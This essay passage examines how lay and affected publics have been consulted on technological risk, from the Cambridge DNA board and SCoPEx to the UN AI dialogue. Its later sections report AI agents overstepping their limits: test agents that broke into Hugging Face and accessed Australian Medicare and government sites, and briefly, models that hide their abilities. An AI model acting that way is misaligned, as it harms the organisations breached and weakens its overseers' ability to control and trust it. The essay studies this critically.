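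An agency could apply this test to a harm with no past cases, because the test accepted a sound method as well as a record of accidents. A similar rule for AI developers would have improved OpenAI's account of Astra by requiring the company to say that it did not know how likely a major attack was, and that the UK government's testers disagreed with it about which model was more likely to stay within its instructions. Lay readers could then have seen which of the experts' judgments were guesses.

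The weakness of the 1986 rule is that the agency decides what counts as credible. Officials might treat people's fears as conjecture if no accepted method can measure the danger, as with a model that hides its abilities.

*Worst Case Analysis* (Masterman, 1989) describes two cases in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ordered agencies to analyse the worst case even though the CEQ had dropped the requirement. The Supreme Court overruled the Ninth Circuit in 1989.

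An agency can also consider a catastrophe but give it little weight because it is unlikely. According to a court opinion published by FindLaw, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rated the environmental impact of severe reactor accidents as "small" because such accidents are extremely unlikely, although their consequences could be serious. Two environmental groups challenged the finding. In a hypothetical case, an accident that kills 10,000 people once in a million years averages one death a century. Someone who lives next to the reactor could understand that calculation and still not consider the risk small.

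The CEQ's rules are no longer in force. In 2025 President Trump revoked the order that had made them binding, and the CEQ concluded that it probably had no authority to keep them. Its *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) took effect on 8 January. The CEQ had received about 108,000 written comments, roughly 90,000 of them form letters, and none changed its conclusion.

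The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) still requires impact statements, but each agency now follows its own procedures. The Interior Department, for instance, rescinded more than 80% of its NEPA regulations in February 2026 and moved its policies into a handbook, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* (2026). Some agencies may still analyse unlikely catastrophes, but no Council on Environmental Quality rule requires them to.

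### The suit against the Large Hadron Collider

In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued in Hawaii to stop the start-up of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator built by the European research centre CERN on the French-Swiss border. They feared that its collisions could destroy the Earth by producing a tiny black hole that would swallow it, a "strangelet" (a hypothetical form of matter) that would convert the planet into more of itself, or a magnetic monopole (a hypothetical particle) that would set off a runaway reaction. They relied on the National Environmental Policy Act because US agencies had helped to pay for the collider without preparing an impact statement.

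CERN's own safety group had reviewed these scenarios and found no basis for concern. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), the federal district court in Hawaii dismissed the suit without examining whether the group was right, because the Act covers only "major Federal actions". The United States had paid about 9% of the construction cost ($531 million of $5.84 billion) and was only a non-voting observer on CERN's council. The judge accepted that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but held that it belonged in the political process. CERN had sent the first beam around the machine 16 days before the ruling.

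Wagner appealed and lost again. In *Luis Sancho v. US Department of Energy* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that a "speculative fear of future harm" did not entitle him to sue. It added that a ruling in his favour would have made no difference, because CERN was not a party to the case and the US government did not control it.

The plaintiffs were almost certainly wrong about the physics, because cosmic rays with more energy than the collider can produce have struck the Earth for billions of years without destroying it. The suit is therefore poor evidence of whether lay people can recognise a real danger. It is more useful as evidence about the courts, because the district court's reasoning about funding and control would have been the same if the danger had been real. No one independent of the project had to check the safety review.

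Plaintiffs in a similar suit over a frontier model would have better evidence of danger than Wagner had, since OpenAI itself rated Astra's hacking ability as Critical. But their suit would probably fail sooner, because this law applies to federal actions, and a private company's release of its own product is not normally one.

### A hundred hours in Cambridge

Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, got a say on a danger that nobody had experienced. In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join genes from different organisms. Some researchers feared that an engineered microbe could escape and spread disease, while others thought the risk was tiny. Scientists had already debated the dangers among themselves at the 1975 Asilomar conference in California. *The Insights of Radical Science in the CRISPR Gene-Editing Era* (Botelho, 2019) notes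 that scholars have long criticised that meeting as insular self-regulation.

The city council held a public hearing on 23 June 1976, the same day the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) released its guidelines for the research. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, warned of a creation that might destroy its creator. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported that the council voted 5–4 the following month for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments. These experiments required P3 or P4 laboratories, the two most secure of the four types in the NIH guidelines. The council later extended the moratorium by three months.

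The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board. He explained his choice of members in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). He rejected a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he expected the two sides to spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He rejected a board of scientists because the dispute had started among scientists, and he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones who had not already made up their minds.

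Sullivan instead appointed nine residents, none of them a research scientist. They included a nun who worked with a local hospital, a former mayor, a former councillor and a member of a neighbourhood committee. But they were not a random sample of Cambridge residents. The chairman was the city's health commissioner, and the other members included a specialist in infectious diseases, a public health nurse and a structural engineer.

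The board had to consider whether research at the P3 level "may have any adverse effect on public health within the City". It could hire scientific consultants with Sullivan's approval, obtain laboratory plans, ask for reports from the biohazard committees at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and answer residents' questions. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*, the board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended letting the research proceed under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's.

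The council adopted the board's proposals in February. Dalton reported at the time in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that Vellucci proposed a complete ban, lost, and then joined the other eight councillors in voting for the rules. The rules capped the research at P3 laboratories and EK-2, a bacterial host that scientists had weakened so that it would be unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. They also set up a five-member Cambridge Biohazards Committee to oversee the work. According to the National Library of Medicine, the rules went beyond the NIH guidelines by requiring that laboratory technicians have representatives on each institution's biohazard committee and that people doing the research have safety training.

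The best evidence that the board understood the hazard is praise from George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research and disliked the board's conclusion. He told The Harvard Crimson that the board had done an important job of educating itself and "exercised sober judgement". He probably would not have said this if he thought the board had misunderstood the question. Matthew Meselson, a biochemist on the other side of the dispute, was also impressed.

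The evidence that the board found something new is weaker. The Crimson reported that the board took its extra conditions from the reports of other groups that had studied the research, so its members seem to have chosen well among other people's ideas. Their choices still mattered for the technicians, who would be among the first to fall ill if containment failed and whom the NIH's rules had not guaranteed a seat.

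The board and the experts also both overlooked deliberate misuse. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA from the start, says that the debate "completely ignored" misuse such as bioterrorism and was almost entirely about accidental release. This may be partly because Sullivan told the board to study containment, monitoring and accidents such as fires, and did not mention anyone who might want to cause harm. A panel on frontier AI could make the same mistake if the developer wrote its questions.

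Later events were a weak test of the board's judgement. Accidents with recombinant DNA turned out to be much less dangerous than many people had feared, and the NIH soon relaxed its guidelines. The board's decision to allow the research with precautions could therefore have looked wise even if the board had misjudged the danger.

The rules lasted, however. In 1981 the council voted 8 to 1 to extend them to private companies and made the companies share the cost of enforcement, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*. The biohazards committee was renamed the Cambridge Biosafety Committee and continued under a city ordinance (City of Cambridge, 1993).

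The rules did not drive the industry out. *Consensus from Controversy* (Feldman and Lowe, 2008) calls the ordinance the most restrictive in the country, but argues that it unexpectedly created a friendly environment for biotechnology companies. MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* reports the researcher Scheffler's finding that settled rules gave companies certainty and assured lenders and property developers that laboratories were a sound long-term investment. Harvard and MIT would have attracted companies anyway, so the ordinance was not the only cause, but the case is reasonable evidence against the claim that public control always drives innovation elsewhere.

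### Four ways to stop an asteroid

There is more evidence about asteroid strikes than about engineered plagues, because astronomers can use craters and sky surveys to estimate how often large objects hit the Earth. In 2014 the defence against asteroids was unproven. Nobody had deliberately changed an asteroid's path until 2022, when NASA crashed a spacecraft into one to test whether it would work.

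In November 2014 NASA and a network called Expert and Citizen Assessment of Science and Technology (ECAST) asked members of the public about the agency's asteroid programme. ECAST's *Informing NASA's Asteroid Initiative* (2014) announced one-day forums in Phoenix and Boston, and there was also a week-long forum online. In all, more than 250 people aged 18 to 82 took part, according to *Informing NASA's Asteroid Initiative* from CSPO, the Arizona State University centre that led the network.

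The organisers selected participants to approximate the US population. Brookings' *NASA considers public values in its asteroid initiative* says that participants compared four defences: civil defence, such as moving people out of the way; a gravity tractor, a spacecraft that flies beside the asteroid and very slowly pulls it off course; a kinetic impactor, which hits the asteroid; and a nuclear blast.

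Engineers can estimate which of these would work for an asteroid of a given size and warning time. They have no special authority on whether a better chance of success is worth putting a nuclear weapon into space, or on how much to spend on an event that may not happen for thousands of years. NASA was therefore asking lay people to judge the part of the problem where they had most to offer.

The participants also discussed asteroid detection and a planned mission to retrieve material from an asteroid. *Bridging the Expert and Citizen Divide*, the organisers' summary, says the aim was to inform NASA's decisions before it made them. Four months after the forums, NASA settled the mission's main design question by choosing to pick up a boulder from a large asteroid instead of capturing a small one whole. NASA also had its own engineers' studies, so the timing alone does not show how much the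 forums contributed. The Trump administration cancelled the mission in 2017.

The organisers think the forums had a lasting effect. CSPO's *A Participatory Technology Assessment of NASA's Asteroid Initiative* lists a March 2018 item on the forums' influence on NASA's planetary defence office. But much of the evidence comes from people with a stake in the method. Tomblin, Worthington and colleagues (2015) wrote the final report, *Informing NASA's Asteroid Initiative*, and several of them worked for the organisations that ran the forums.

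### A balloon in Norfolk

In 2011 a British research project called SPICE planned to fly a balloon about a kilometre above a disused airfield in Norfolk and pump water up to it through a hose. The water was harmless, but the researchers wanted to test equipment that could one day spray particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. Spraying the particles might also disturb rainfall in countries that had never agreed to it.

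The research councils that funded SPICE, a geoengineering project, required its trial to pass an independent review first, and one criterion was that the team understand the public's views. *Deliberating Stratospheric Aerosols for Climate Geoengineering and the SPICE Project* (Pidgeon et al., 2013) reports on day-and-a-half workshops with 32 members of the public in Cardiff, Norwich and Nottingham. Almost all the participants were willing to let the trial go ahead, but very few were comfortable with using the technology on the climate.

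Those answers are consistent. The participants understood that spraying water over Norfolk would hurt nobody, and that the danger lay in what might follow. An expert safety review could have missed that danger because its job would have been to assess the balloon itself. But critics of geoengineering had raised the concern for years, so the workshops confirmed it rather than uncovered it.

The researchers called off the trial in May 2012. They cited the lack of rules for this kind of research and a patent application by people connected with the project, which raised the question of who would profit. Campaign groups had also opposed the trial, though the public workshops had, if anything, pointed towards going ahead.

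The participants' distinction would also be useful for frontier AI. A company may harm nobody by training a model to find flaws in its own software, and people may accept the training while wanting limits on what the company does with the model later. But the comparison is imperfect. A water hose can't leave the airfield by itself, but AI agents can act outside a test, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face.

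### What panels on AI have discussed

Ordinary people in Britain came closest to a major debate on frontier risk in late 2023, when governments met at Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit. Connected by Data, a British campaign group, recruited 11 members of the public for a People's Panel on AI. The panel spent several days at events around the summit and questioned experts. Its recommendations included a global body to govern AI that has citizens as members, more public involvement in the UK's own rules, and training for workers whose jobs would change.

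The panel's recommendations are more about who should govern AI than about which of its abilities are too dangerous. That is a reasonable choice for a group with a few days and a very broad subject, but it gives no evidence of how well its members could have judged a test of a model's hacking or virology skills. They also attended the fringe events rather than the official summit at Bletchley, where governments discussed misuse and loss of control.

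It is hard to find a public panel from 2025 or 2026 that heard test results for a particular model and judged whether its biological or hacking ability, or the risk of losing control of it, was acceptable. Lack of evidence does not seem to be the reason, since OpenAI's system card for Astra alone would have given such a panel several days' work.

### Spotting hazards and choosing safeguards

Only some of these panels could have revealed a danger that the experts had overlooked, but all could have shown what people want done about a danger once it is explained to them.

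| Panel | Understood the hazard? | Found something experts had missed? | Set conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge board, 1976–77 | Yes, according to scientists on both sides | No clear example; missed deliberate misuse | Yes, and the council made them law |
| NASA forums, 2014 | Well enough to compare four defences | No clear example | Gave preferences and values; NASA decided |
| SPICE workshops, 2011 | Yes; separated the trial from later use | No clear example; repeated a known concern | Accepted the trial but not the use of the technology |
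| People's Panel on AI, 2023 | Discussed AI in general, not one model's abilities | No clear example | Made recommendations that nobody had to follow |

The third column gives little reason to hope that a citizens' panel will spot a danger that specialists missed. The Cambridge board came closest to a full investigation, but it still overlooked the threat that worries many biosecurity experts today. This may be partly because panel members learn about a hazard from the experts who testify, so they tend to focus on the dangers those experts raise.

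The people who saw something new, such as the Cumbrian farmers and the Denver residents, were not a cross-section of the public. An organiser who wants that kind of knowledge about AI would probably do better to interview hospital staff or software volunteers than to rely on a lottery to select them. But in no case here did affected people predict a wholly new harm before it happened.

There is better evidence that members of the public can judge safeguards. The Cambridge board set a limit on dangerous experiments and ensured that technicians were represented on safety committees. The SPICE participants distinguished between research and use. Neither group needed to know how to splice a gene or design a hose, and neither panicked, although the mayor and some campaigners in Cambridge had encouraged alarm. One residents' group had claimed that an accident with DNA could be worse than a nuclear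 explosion.

The Cambridge case also weakens the argument that the public always wants too much caution. In the summer of 1976, residents packed the council chamber and the mayor wanted a ban, but nine residents who spent a hundred hours on the question voted to allow the research. Part of the difference was surely that the city manager looked for members without strong views. But time mattered too, since participants had about eight hours in the NASA forums and perhaps twelve in the SPICE workshops, and neither group produced anything as detailed as the Cambridge rules.

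None of these panels set a numerical limit on risk, which the third view of frontier risk would require. The Cambridge ceiling limited the type of experiment, so it was more like a capability threshold than a risk threshold. Lay panels may find that kind of limit manageable. The board may also have chosen it simply because the NIH guidelines already sorted experiments into levels.

### How closely the cases resemble frontier AI

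Cambridge is the closest match to frontier AI. Scientists disagreed about a new danger, the institutions that wanted the research were also judging its safety, and the rules required stricter precautions for more dangerous work, as frontier safety frameworks now do. The board had an advantage that a panel on AI would lack, because the council could forbid an experiment anywhere in the city, though one councillor warned that scientists stopped from working in their laboratories would "do it in their basements in Belmont", a neighbouring town. A model can be used from any country, and if someone steals or publishes its weights, no council can recall them.

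The Cambridge board also had the advantage of time, working for about five months of a six-month moratorium. AI developers do not have to wait for a panel, and OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its warning about the model, about a fifth of the time the Cambridge board worked. Cambridge's solution was to have the board set general rules once and a standing committee apply them to each new laboratory.

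SPICE and the NASA forums were easier cases than frontier AI. SPICE's Norfolk trial had a single site, a funder that could stop it and no commercial deadline. NASA controlled its own mission and could wait for the forums. Asteroids also don't react to defences, whereas attackers can look for ways around an AI model's safeguards.

The collider resembles frontier AI in a less encouraging way. It was one machine, but its feared harm would have reached everyone on Earth, and the people who objected could not get a hearing from any institution with authority over it. This was partly because federal courts hear only certain kinds of complaint, and partly because nobody had set up the kind of political process that the judge recommended.

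### Testing lay panels against a second group of experts

Researchers could test whether lay panels spot hazards that specialists miss. Before each of several model releases, they would give the same evidence to lay panels and an ordinary expert panel, and ask each panel to list the ways people might be harmed. A year later, they would check each list against the incidents that had happened.

Almost any extra panel will think of something that the first one missed, so the fair test is whether adding lay people helps more than adding more experts. After an expert panel wrote its list, a second expert panel, a randomly chosen lay panel and a panel of people with relevant local knowledge, such as hospital staff and software volunteers, would each write one without seeing the first. The lay groups could question specialists who had no part in writing any of the lists.

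If the second expert panel foresaw 20% of the incidents the first had missed, and the software volunteers and hospital staff foresaw 50%, the researchers would need about 40 missed incidents to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if several incidents had the same cause. Most of the incidents would not need to be disasters. Break-ins, false accusations and failed safeguards would count, provided that people who did not know which panel had made each prediction judged whether it matched an incident. Each list would also need a maximum length, or a panel could score well by listing every harm it could think of.

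This method would not work for choosing limits, since there is no correct limit to compare the answers with. Researchers could instead test whether the answers are stable, by giving the same evidence to several lay panels and several expert panels and comparing the limits they choose. If one lay panel accepted a yearly risk of 1 in 100 and another, chosen in the same way, refused anything above 1 in a million, the limit would depend on who happened to be selected. Researchers could also give half the panels the risk in percentages and half in odds. Members of the public who answered a survey on extinction risk gave very different answers in the two formats, and a panel that has had time to think should be more consistent.

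The incident record would always be biased towards visible harms. A stolen password shows up within a year, but an ability nobody has used yet does not, so the test would cover ordinary misuse better than the rare catastrophes at the centre of frontier safety rules. Simulated disasters could fill part of the gap. AISI already builds such exercises for models, and could let each panel's members predict where a simulated hospital or software project would fail.

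## Who speaks for those affected when a risk is global?

A panel may judge a risk well without representing the people exposed to it. Cambridge could appoint its own residents to a panel, but anyone who wants to consult the people exposed to a frontier model has to choose among eight billion.

### The all-affected principle

Under the all-affected principle in democratic theory, everyone whom a decision affects should have a part in making it. *The All Affected Interests Principle* (Warren, 2017) gives the intuition behind it: "I should want to have a say in decisions that significantly affect my life."

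In *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), the political philosopher Robert Goodin argues that actual effects can't determine who should take part in a decision, because who is affected depends on what is decided, and what is decided depends on who takes part. Suppose a developer lets affected people decide whether it should release a model. If they approve, criminals may use the model against a hospital in Nairobi, whose patients would then count as affected. If they refuse, the model won't harm those patients, although they may miss out on a drug it would have helped to discover.

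Goodin avoids this circularity by including everyone whom any possible decision might affect. Because the choice of topic also affects people, he counts possible decisions on every question that might come up. Taken strictly, the principle would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything.

A critical paper, *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, accepts Goodin's reading as the only coherent one but concludes that it defeats the principle's purpose, which was to determine who belongs to which democratic unit. The paper adds that the principle also takes away the claim to a vote from people whom a decision does not affect. A risk to the international financial system affects nearly everyone, so in that case the principle excludes hardly anyone.

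When a risk is global, the term "affected community" becomes much less useful. It picked out people living in vehicles in San José and hill farmers in Cumbria, but for a global risk it covers everyone, including the developer's own staff and the people who would gain from a release. A company could poll its paying customers and truthfully claim to have consulted affected people.

### Exposure, choice and first harm

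One reply is to give more say to people with more at stake. *Future People, the All Affected Principle* notes that this version of the all affected principle fits best if democracy is a way of adding up interests. Angell and Huseby (2020) argue in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* that a person's vote on a decision should count in proportion to how much the decision affects her interests. On a decision that could cause power cuts, the vote of someone on home dialysis in a town with a fragile power grid would count for more than the vote of someone with a generator.

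Weighting votes by people's stakes requires someone to measure those stakes, and the available estimates of frontier risk differ severalfold. Whoever chose the estimate would also decide how votes are distributed. For the very worst outcomes the weights would be equal, because everyone stands to lose their life. Weighting is easier to defend for committee seats, such as those Cambridge guaranteed to laboratory technicians, than for votes.

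Another reply, in line with the moral argument for participation, is to favour people who cannot refuse the risk. A bank that buys access to a model can cancel its contract, but people who are not customers do not have that option. But those who cannot refuse still number in the billions.

An organiser could also start with the people who would be hurt first. For hacking, these are probably the people who run websites and maintain shared software and hospital computers, and they are few enough to find. The approach depends on forecasting where harm will begin, which is much harder for an epidemic. The first victims also may not be the worst off, since a company may restore its servers in a week while a patient whose operation was delayed by the attack does not recover. For hacking, this still seems the most usable of the three replies, at least for deciding whom to interview about safeguards.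 But it does not give software volunteers a special right to decide how much risk everyone else should accept.

### The Saami Council and a Harvard balloon

In 2021 the Saami, an Indigenous people of roughly 80,000 to 100,000 in northern Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia, influenced research on a technology that could affect the whole planet. The research was SCoPEx, an experiment that the Harvard professors David Keith and Frank Keutsch designed to measure how particles behave in the stratosphere. Like SPICE in Britain, it was meant to inform work on cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight.

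The Keutsch Group, a research team, wanted to launch its first balloon flight from the Esrange Space Center in Kiruna, in the far north of Sweden, which is part of the Saami homeland. The flight would have tested the equipment's steering, power and communications without releasing any particles. The team had looked for an American operator, but none could offer a suitable launch in early summer 2021, partly because of the pandemic. It described the flight as fairly standard, since there had been an estimated 300 or more stratospheric balloon flights in 2019, and noted that the balloon would land where very few people live.

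Harvard had appointed an outside advisory committee in 2019, and the SCoPEx team had promised not to fly without its approval. In a letter to the committee dated 24 February 2021, *SCoPEx plans for test flights at the Swedish Space Corporation in Kiruna*, the Saami Council and three Swedish environmental groups asked it to cancel the flight. They complained that the project had reached an agreement with the Swedish Space Corporation without any dialogue with the Saami, the Swedish government or Swedish researchers. They added that Harvard had chosen the committee and that almost all its members were US citizens or residents.

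The signatories also objected to the technology itself, warning that it could disrupt weather patterns and the food and water of billions of people. They wanted no development without "full, global consensus on its acceptability". The research team had argued that no single project should have to answer questions such as who may decide to cool the planet. The signatories replied that the test flight was part of a larger plan and that those questions had to be answered first.

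The committee recommended that the team engage with people in Sweden before doing any research there, and expected this to delay the flight until 2022. The state-owned Swedish Space Corporation then cancelled the flight (*Controversial test flight aimed at cooling the planet cancelled*, The Jakarta Post, 2021). The researchers supported a suspension. Kahn and Levien report in The Harvard Crimson that the Saami Council started a petition in June to end the whole project. The team had suspended its work by August 2023, and in March 2024 two Harvard vice provosts, Shaw and Stock, announced in *An Update on SCoPEx* that Keutsch was no longer pursuing the experiment.

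The Saami Council therefore got the result it wanted, although the engagement the committee had recommended never took place. Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down* attributes the lack of field tests to opposition from environmentalists and Indigenous residents.

The council had a strong claim to a say over a launch from Saami land. *Widespread opposition to solar geoengineering halts test flight*, published by the campaign site Geoengineering Monitor, invokes the Saami right to free, prior and informed consent under the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. That right depends on who lives on the land, so the claim holds even though the balloon was nearly harmless.

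Its claim to speak about the technology was no stronger than anyone else's. Nobody had asked farmers in a country threatened by drought, who might have wanted the research or opposed it more fiercely. Requiring global consensus would also let one country block a project that all the others wanted.

The Saami Council had some leverage because the balloon needed a launch site and the company that would launch it belonged to a government that answers to voters. By contrast, an AI developer no longer depends on any one site once it has finished training a model.

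Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* (2024), by a former chair of the committee, quotes one of the project's lead investigators as saying "if we do this again, we won't be open in the same way", and treats this as a worrying sign that research may go out of public view. The former chair thinks the committee started too late. SCoPEx was already several years old, so the committee looked like an afterthought and could not influence the early choices. The committee and the researchers also struggled over which of them should lead the public engagement.

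Ten members of the committee conclude in *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* (Jinnah, Talati and colleagues, 2024) that standard or central rules, set up in advance, can reduce such tensions. The same reasoning applies to AI. If only some developers announce their dangerous models early, as OpenAI did with Astra, they will attract objections that more secretive rivals escape. Requiring every developer to announce them early would remove that disadvantage.

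### Sampling the world

Organisers have also tried to hear from people worldwide by consulting a small sample. In September 2009 the Danish Board of Technology coordinated World Wide Views on Global Warming, a project that brought together about 4,000 people in 38 countries. Each country held a meeting of roughly 100 people on the same day, and all participants read the same briefing, discussed the same questions and voted. About nine in ten thought a new climate deal was urgent, but the Copenhagen climate summit that December ended without a binding one.

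The Global Assembly of 2021 brought 100 people from different countries into one discussion. Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly* explains that the organisers drew 100 points on the globe by lottery, using NASA population density data, and found a community organisation near each point to recruit participants. Such a lottery gives India and China about 18 places each on average. The members met online for 68 hours over 11 weeks, mostly in groups of four to six with translators. *Global Assembly demands climate action* (2021) reports that members, including workers from India, China and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, read out their declaration at COP26, the UN climate summit in Glasgow.

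The Global Assembly's members varied more in background than in opinion. *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023) found that few of them questioned the growth of capitalist economies or the reality of climate change. The evaluators suspect that the experts set the limits of the discussion. Experts gave evidence in recorded talks, which left little room for questions, and many members treated the facilitators as teachers and one another as classmates. Some members had poor internet connections or lived in war zones, and translation from English varied in quality.

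Curato and colleagues concluded that the Global Assembly drew attention to a new way of making decisions but had trouble influencing the negotiations. Curato had chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees, so she was unlikely to be biased against it. The evaluators focused their interviews on disadvantaged members, which may have made the practical problems look more common than they were. One of their recommendations is that future assemblies include people from the places climate change affects most.

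The Collective Intelligence Project, which ran the 2023 exercise on AI risks for OpenAI, now does similar work worldwide. Its *Democracy and AI* describes six rounds of its Global Dialogues in 2025, which involved more than 10,000 people in over 70 countries. The organisers choose participants to match set proportions of the population, use AI to translate and guide the discussion, and then look for opinions that different groups share.

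Only 28% of participants agreed that an AI system should override established rules if it calculates a better outcome, but 58% thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives. The second finding complicates the assumption that governments can simply speak for their people.

The Collective Intelligence Project reports that Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the UK and US AI safety institutes used the findings from its dialogues to question their assumptions and decide what to test. It also reports that governments on three continents drew on the findings in advisory reports and purchasing plans. These are the project's own claims about dialogues it organised, and it does not identify any model whose release changed because of them.

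### What a thousand people can represent

A random sample of a thousand people can measure quite accurately how global opinion is split. If half of them accept some limit on risk, the true share worldwide is probably within about three percentage points of half. The size of the world's population has almost no effect on this margin. Real samples are less accurate because some people refuse to take part and others have no internet connection.

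A sample of a thousand people is too small to show much about each country. Ten thousand people over six rounds is about 1,700 a round, or about 24 for each of 70 countries if spread evenly. With 24 people, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way. Small communities are even less likely to be represented than they would be on Frazier's council, since a random draw of 1,000 people from the world has about a one in a hundred chance of including a single Saami.

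Resembling a population does not give a thousand people the authority to speak for it. The Global Assembly's organisers said its members represented only themselves. They were not elected and cannot be voted out. They can tell a government what people like them thought after hearing the evidence, which is useful if the government wants to know. The Saami Council, by contrast, did not resemble the world's population, but it answered to its member Saami organisations and could campaign for years.

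Future people cannot take part in decisions about global risks. They may have the most at stake in a permanent catastrophe, so a system that weighted votes strictly by interest might give them most of the votes, which people alive today would have to cast. Some governments have appointed spokespeople for them. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review public bodies and make recommendations, and the bodies must publish a response. In 2024 UN member states adopted a non-binding Declaration on Future Generations.

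A spokesperson can ask who will live with a decision in 50 years but cannot check the answer with those people. The Saami Council appealed to future generations when it welcomed the end of SCoPEx. Keith and Keutsch could have appealed to future generations in defence of the experiment, since those generations will also have to live in a hotter climate.

### The UN panel and the Geneva dialogue

The UN has recently given governments a more formal role in AI. It selected the 40 members of its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI from more than 2,600 candidates through an open call and independent review. EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) states that they serve in a personal capacity, independent of governments and companies. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from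 the Philippines.

The panel's preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, warns that safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing capabilities. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) says the report also identifies a lack of robust ways to evaluate AI agents. The panel draws experts from every region, so it may notice dangers that a mostly American or British group would miss. But its job is to provide evidence, and no member is there to represent an affected community.

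The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026), Finlay, who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI, had contrasted the UN's approach with June's G7 summit, where heads of state sat down with technology executives while the rest of the world looked on.

In Geneva every government had an equal seat. Civil society groups could attend and speak, and the Association for Progressive Communications gave a keynote address in the session for senior officials (APC, 2026). Members of the public could send written comments in the six months beforehand, but the UN did not convene a representative sample of the public.

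Attendance figures for the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance differ. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026) reports more than 3,000, with delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 other organisations. According to Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the co-chairs cited 2,200 people from over 100 countries. Some figures may include people who registered or joined online.

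A place at a global meeting is of little use to experts who cannot get a visa to attend. African representatives complained that high refusal rates keep their experts out of such meetings, according to G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*.

Governments' priorities may differ from other people's. In the more than 1,500 written submissions the UN received, governments were the only group that ranked building countries' own AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. People who write to the UN about AI are not typical, so this is weak evidence of what the public wants. Governments may also be right that a country without AI expertise cannot do much about safety.

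A post by lawyers on EJIL: Talk! found that governments also disagreed about principles. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights in their statements, while the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, did not. The post rated access to AI as the theme most likely to produce commitments, and found little in the statements about where governments would deal with AI as a threat to peace or security. Chatham House expects the process to help countries link their rules and agree on basic safety standards, but not to counter the dominance of the United States and China. The Dialogue published a summary by its co-chairs and meets next in New York in May 2027. A government can object to a particular model at the Dialogue, but the developer does not have to answer.

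### Hugging Face and Medicare

Some of the people and organisations harmed by frontier models can now be identified. Hugging Face disclosed an attack on its systems on 16 July 2026, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR published an independent investigation in August, and Axios reported in September that a US senator had opened an inquiry. Hugging Face is a well-known company with its own engineers, and it had little difficulty getting attention.

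An Australian agency waited much longer for notice. On 18 June, an unreleased OpenAI model gained access to non-public statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that OpenAI learned of the breach in August, while reviewing its training after the Hugging Face attack. It emailed the government at a publicly listed address on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public later that month. OpenAI said the model had not reached any personal health records.

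On 6 October a parliamentary committee in Sydney questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. Sam Altman, the company's head, had declined to appear. Kwon apologised and said OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone. He agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. If so, Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, could not have asked for an investigation or an apology until OpenAI chose to write.

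OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and said it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about similar incidents. It promised to notify future victims immediately, even if its information is incomplete. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that OpenAI had already alerted the state of New South Wales to another intrusion within 48 hours. The company is also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 and setting up a local taskforce. The Australian government has started its own investigation, and is considering whether the breach broke the law and whether to make incident reports mandatory, as California has done for serious incidents. OpenAI told a committee that it would welcome mandatory reporting.

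Nobody could have consulted Services Australia as a likely victim before June, because nobody knew which websites the model would enter. Companies can notify victims promptly without knowing in advance who they will be. After the breach, Australia's elected politicians could question the company in public, and OpenAI had business reasons to send a senior executive. A small charity among the 100 organisations, or an agency in a country where OpenAI has few customers, may get only the email.

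### Settling who should be heard

Better records would help organisers decide whom to invite. OpenAI already knows which organisations its agents entered, and a regulator could publish the list by country and type of organisation, leaving out names where they would help attackers. If the same types kept appearing, such as public agencies with old websites, organisers would have good reason to start with the people who run them. If the victims seemed random, a lottery would make more sense.

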